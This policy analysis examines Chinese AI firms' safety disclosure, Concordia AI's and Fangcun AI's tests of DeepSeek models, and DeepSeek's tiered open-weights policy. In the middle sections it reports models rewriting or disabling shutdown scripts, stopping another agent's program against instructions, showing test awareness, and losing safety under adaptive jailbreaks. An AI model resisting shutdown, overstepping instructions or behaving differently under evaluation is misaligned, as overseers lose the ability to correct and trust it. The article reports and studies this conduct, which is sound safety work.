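In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of how often Chinese developers report safety tests. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found nothing for 813 releases and could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31. Nine of those results were available at or before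 launch.

Antipov (2026) gives more detail in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, written for a Russian security site. Another 16 results came out after the model did, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The timing of the other six is unclear. Only four of the nine launch documents dealt with how the model behaves, and only three included tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Of these, Z.ai's document for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment. This was an improvement on the previous version, GLM-5.2. When CAISI, the American government's testing centre, assessed that version, it noted that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber benchmarks.

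The count measures what companies publish, and they may also test in private. DeepSeek seems to have done so. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. They add that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such information confidential.

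The count also gives every release equal weight. A company that tested its largest model thoroughly, published the results, and then released 19 small variants without new tests would score 5 per cent, although it had tested the model most likely to be dangerous. And the count starts in 2021, two years before any company had a frontier safety framework. SemiAnalysis found no published result for 93 per cent of reasoning models, which is hardly better than the 95 per cent for all releases. This is more worrying than the overall figure, because reasoning models are newer and often more capable.

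No Western figure is directly comparable. The closest is in University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which reports that four of 30 leading AI agents, or 13 per cent, had their own formal safety and evaluation documents. But that study covered a selection of prominent products, whereas SemiAnalysis counted nearly everything. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harm, while Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies did not. Chinese developers clearly publish less than those three leaders, but it is not known whether they publish less than other Western developers. Applying SemiAnalysis's method to every model from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI could answer that question.

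### Concordia AI tests a DeepSeek model

The most detailed public evidence about a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but could not change or veto its findings. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

A fixed fee removes an auditor's most direct incentive to please the client, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. Researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, whereas nobody does either for AI auditors. Concordia also helped write the standard it applied, a framework whose red lines DeepSeek later used, but it still published some embarrassing results.

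The tests were "black-box", meaning Concordia judged the model's responses to requests sent through an interface, without examining its internal workings. It tested the model with and without guardrails, and compared it with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control), the DeepSeek model was less capable of dangerous work than the best closed models and the best open ones. It could help someone find and exploit a software flaw but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests, and it might help with laboratory problems that would otherwise stop a novice.

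A weaker model can still be easier to misuse. When testers kept adapting their attempts to get around its safeguards, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points, with the largest gain in biology.

In the result that attracted the most attention, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12 per cent with them.

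Concordia warns that the model often showed signs of test awareness, particularly on the shutdown benchmark, which makes the 40 per cent hard to interpret. The true rate would be higher if this awareness made the model behave better than usual, but might be lower if it led the model to treat the scenario as a puzzle and look for a way past the obstacle. The problem is common. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 60 per cent for such awareness.

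Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, also found something similar in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. It ran 34 evaluations in October without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The researchers thought that its tendency to prioritise finishing a task could override caution. If so, a clear instruction is a simple remedy, provided that whoever writes the prompt includes it.

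Both groups found that the newer models were safer than earlier DeepSeek models in several respects, so the company had probably done some safety work before it had a public policy. But Concordia's assessment appeared about three months after V4 Pro's weights became available in August, too late to affect the release. That delay was more than twice the median in SemiAnalysis's count.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

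On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's testers ask in each area what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

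DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to release its weights, because the last question has different answers for each. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), testers must switch off the service's guardrails when they examine any model that DeepSeek plans to release as open weights. A model that passes as a chatbot on DeepSeek's website may therefore still fail as a download.

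DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each area, by comparing it with the best models from other companies:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may host it and release the weights once it passes the normal assessment.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with its red lines, apply stricter safeguards, consider releasing the model in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
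- **L3:** It matches or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek may not release the weights unless its analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and staff record that margin internally.

DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists options including pausing, releasing a different version or removing the dangerous ability.

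The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the company may invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will therefore judge the safety of releases they have spent months preparing. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That separation should help evaluators report test results honestly, although the committee can still decide what to do about them.

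### One model with four ratings

To illustrate the tiers, suppose testers score a hypothetical model from 0 to 100 for dangerous ability in each area, and score its strongest rivals the same way.

| Area | Strongest open model | Strongest closed model | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 90 | 78 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 60 | 85 | 52 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 80 | 83 | L3 |
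| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 35 | L1 |

The new model scores 62 on average, compared with about 59 for the open models and about 78 for the closed ones, so a single overall rating would put it in L2. Separate ratings for each area put it in L3 for manipulation, where it outperforms every rival. Because releasing the weights releases the model's abilities in all four areas, the L3 rating determines how the whole model must be handled. The committee would have to find a documented safety margin for manipulation, or DeepSeek would have to keep the model on its own servers.

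Now suppose DeepSeek waits six months, and rivals meanwhile release open models that score 82 on cyberattacks and 84 on manipulation. DeepSeek's model is as dangerous as before, but it is now L1 in every area, so DeepSeek can release the weights without the committee's approval.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since withholding a tool protects hardly anybody if criminals can already download a better one. But the tiers have the same weakness as the clauses about competitors in the leading American frameworks, which is that a careless rival can lower the standard. DeepSeek can also lower it. If the committee approves an L2 model and that model becomes the strongest open one, everything weaker is then L1.

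The red lines are not supposed to change, but they matter directly only for models in L2 and L3. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Cheng says that DeepSeek will record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as what it adds to existing models. If the committee takes the cumulative record seriously, it could catch a series of releases that each add only a little risk.

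Measurement errors could make a rating too high or too low. DeepSeek can test rivals' closed models only through their public services, where filters may hide some of the models' capabilities. That would make the frontier look weaker than it is and put DeepSeek's own model in too high a tier. Weak testing of its own model would put it in too low a tier.

The August model that Concordia tested would probably have been rated L1 in every area, because it was weaker than the best open models in all of them. The new policy would then have let DeepSeek release it without asking the committee, despite what it did to shutdown scripts. The tiers depend mainly on ability, and a model of modest ability can still behave badly. Testers would have to notice such behavior in the ordinary assessment, where DeepSeek says it also looks at a model's tendencies.

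### What DeepSeek borrowed and what it added

Much of the policy, including its thresholds, dangerous-capability tests, model cards and committee, has precedents in earlier Western frameworks. Its four risk areas nearly match those in the EU's Code of Practice, which also covers radiological and nuclear risks. The code also calls for a safety margin and already contains a version of the comparison with open models. Its rules on protecting weights from theft do not apply to a model weaker than one that anyone can download. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's red lines refer to version 2.0 of the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

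DeepSeek's committee has its source in China's national rules on research ethics. Since December 2023, these have required organisations that do sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, the same minimum as DeepSeek's, and they call for a member from outside the organisation. DeepSeek seems to have added the power to approve releases to a committee that it may have had to set up anyway.

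The main addition is a set of rules for open weights. Most Western frameworks are written for models that stay under the developer's control, so they rely heavily on monitoring and filters. DeepSeek tells its staff to prefer safeguards that still work after release, such as cleaning the training data. It also plans to follow public reports about its released models and accept complaints.

Testing with the guardrails off is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't cover training away the model's refusals, which downloaders commonly do. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what an attacker could achieve. DeepSeek could add such a test fairly easily, because it has the weights, the computers and the engineers.

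### A lag of 38 months, or perhaps one year

DeepSeek's policy came just over 38 months after Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. Different parts of the practice arrived at different times.

| Date | Event | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments | 8 |
| December 2024 | 17 companies sign the Chinese commitments | 15 |
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish a framework | 22 |
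| By September 2025 | DeepSeek reportedly completes a private risk evaluation | 24 |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI publishes its assessment of V4 Pro | 38 |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its policy | 38 |

The gap in ability is far smaller. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that people in Silicon Valley were praising it for matching the newer Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. Other measurements of cyber skills put the best open models up to seven months behind. By these figures, the policy took five to ten times as long to arrive as the ability did.

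That comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek, because Anthropic wrote its policy well before its models were dangerous enough to need one. A better starting point might be May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its stronger protections against biological misuse. A company seven months behind would have reached a similar point around December 2025, and DeepSeek's policy came a year after that. The delay may be shorter still, because Concordia found DeepSeek's V4 Pro weaker than its strongest Chinese rivals.

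Western followers such as Meta and Microsoft were also slow, taking about 17 months even with the Paris summit as a deadline. DeepSeek had no such deadline because it had not signed the Seoul commitments. When DeepSeek's policy appeared, most other Chinese developers, including the much richer Alibaba and Tencent, had no comparable public policy, so the lag for China as a whole is still growing.

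Safety practices that need no announcement seem to have spread faster. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before DeepSeek had published anything about tiers, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 without a framework requiring it to.

### Why DeepSeek did it

European law is the best explanation for the contents of DeepSeek's policy. The AI Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those that pose systemic risk. Four months after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of such models, DeepSeek published a document that uses the Act's term "systemic risk", covers the code's risk areas and summarises an internal framework, as the code sometimes requires. Concordia, the assessor it chose, was one of 20 organisations that the EU's AI Office had invited to a workshop on standards for outside evaluators. This does not prove that DeepSeek had Europe in mind,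 because the code is also convenient for anyone to copy.

DeepSeek has foreign users. Fangcun said that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week after its release, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek gives its weights away under a permissive licence, so many of these users pay somebody else to run the model. Europe can stop an unsafe airline from landing, but it cannot easily stop a German company from using weights it has already downloaded. The threat of losing market access is therefore weaker for DeepSeek than it was for Garuda, Indonesia's national airline.

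The timing of DeepSeek's policy is consistent with a concern for reputation. In the two months before the policy, news organisations reported SemiAnalysis's count and Fangcun's shutdown tests, and American officials accused Chinese developers of copying models through distillation. In the week the policy came out, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called for limits on the pace of AI development. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu 刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January for safety reasons. A company that wants to be treated as a leading developer has reason to talk about safety when the leading developers do. However, a 12-page policy with internal approvals must have taken longer than a week to write, and DeepSeek had hired Concordia before these events.

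DeepSeek's managers may also simply believe that the risks are real. The reported private evaluation in 2025 is the best evidence for this, because an unpublicized evaluation does nothing for a company's reputation. But it may have been meant for officials, in which case it would be evidence of state pressure.

That pressure exists, but it is mixed. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders put economic growth first after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when they thought the country was behind. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave them new confidence, and they urged local governments to adopt AI faster, even in critical infrastructure, while promising to write and improve AI laws. In September 2026 a national standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Antipov notes that it covers AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or escapes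 from a closed environment, but sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models. Chinese rules deal mainly with applications, content and the behaviour of agents, so no regulator required DeepSeek to write tiers for its weights.

State rules therefore explain the committee, and European law probably explains much of the text. Belief in the risk may explain the testing, and concern for reputation may explain the decision to publish. Other companies' behaviour could help distinguish these causes. If European law matters most, Alibaba and Moonshot should publish similar policies within a year or so, because they also have many foreign users, while companies that sell mainly in China should not. If Beijing is driving the change, all nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count should act at about the same time, whatever their markets.

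### Beijing and open models

The Chinese government has encouraged open models for years. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it called for a thriving open-source community and suggested that universities give students credit for contributing. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Freely available model weights help adoption because a hospital or a city government can run a model on its own computers and adapt it without asking permission.

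Openness has also won Chinese companies influence abroad. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese models, especially open ones, seemed to have caught up with or even overtaken foreign rivals, and it examined the policy implications of their global spread. Restricting the weights of the best models would give up some of that influence, and might lead users abroad to adopt another country's open models instead.

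DeepSeek has been careful not to contradict this position. Its policy begins by restating the company's commitment to open weights, and presents the tiers as a way to manage the risks of release while keeping the benefits. Most of DeepSeek's models would fall under L1 or L2. Only an L3 model might have to stay on DeepSeek's servers. Foreign companies unwilling to send their data to China would then have to use an older version or another company's model.

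This gives DeepSeek a commercial reason to avoid an L3 rating, or to find a safety margin when it gets one. Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek will probably face an L2 case first. On the day it published its policy, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model. If a new DeepSeek model overtakes Kimi in programming, that model will probably be at least as good at hacking, and the committee will have to decide whether to release its weights when Moonshot's are already available.

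The Chinese government could make the decision for DeepSeek. Attackers can use open models against Chinese banks and power stations as easily as against foreign ones, and officials might see the strongest models as strategic assets that China should not give away. But the government wants nine in ten people and businesses to use AI by 2030, so it has little reason to slow the supply of free models. For now, the rule on L3 weights depends on DeepSeek alone.
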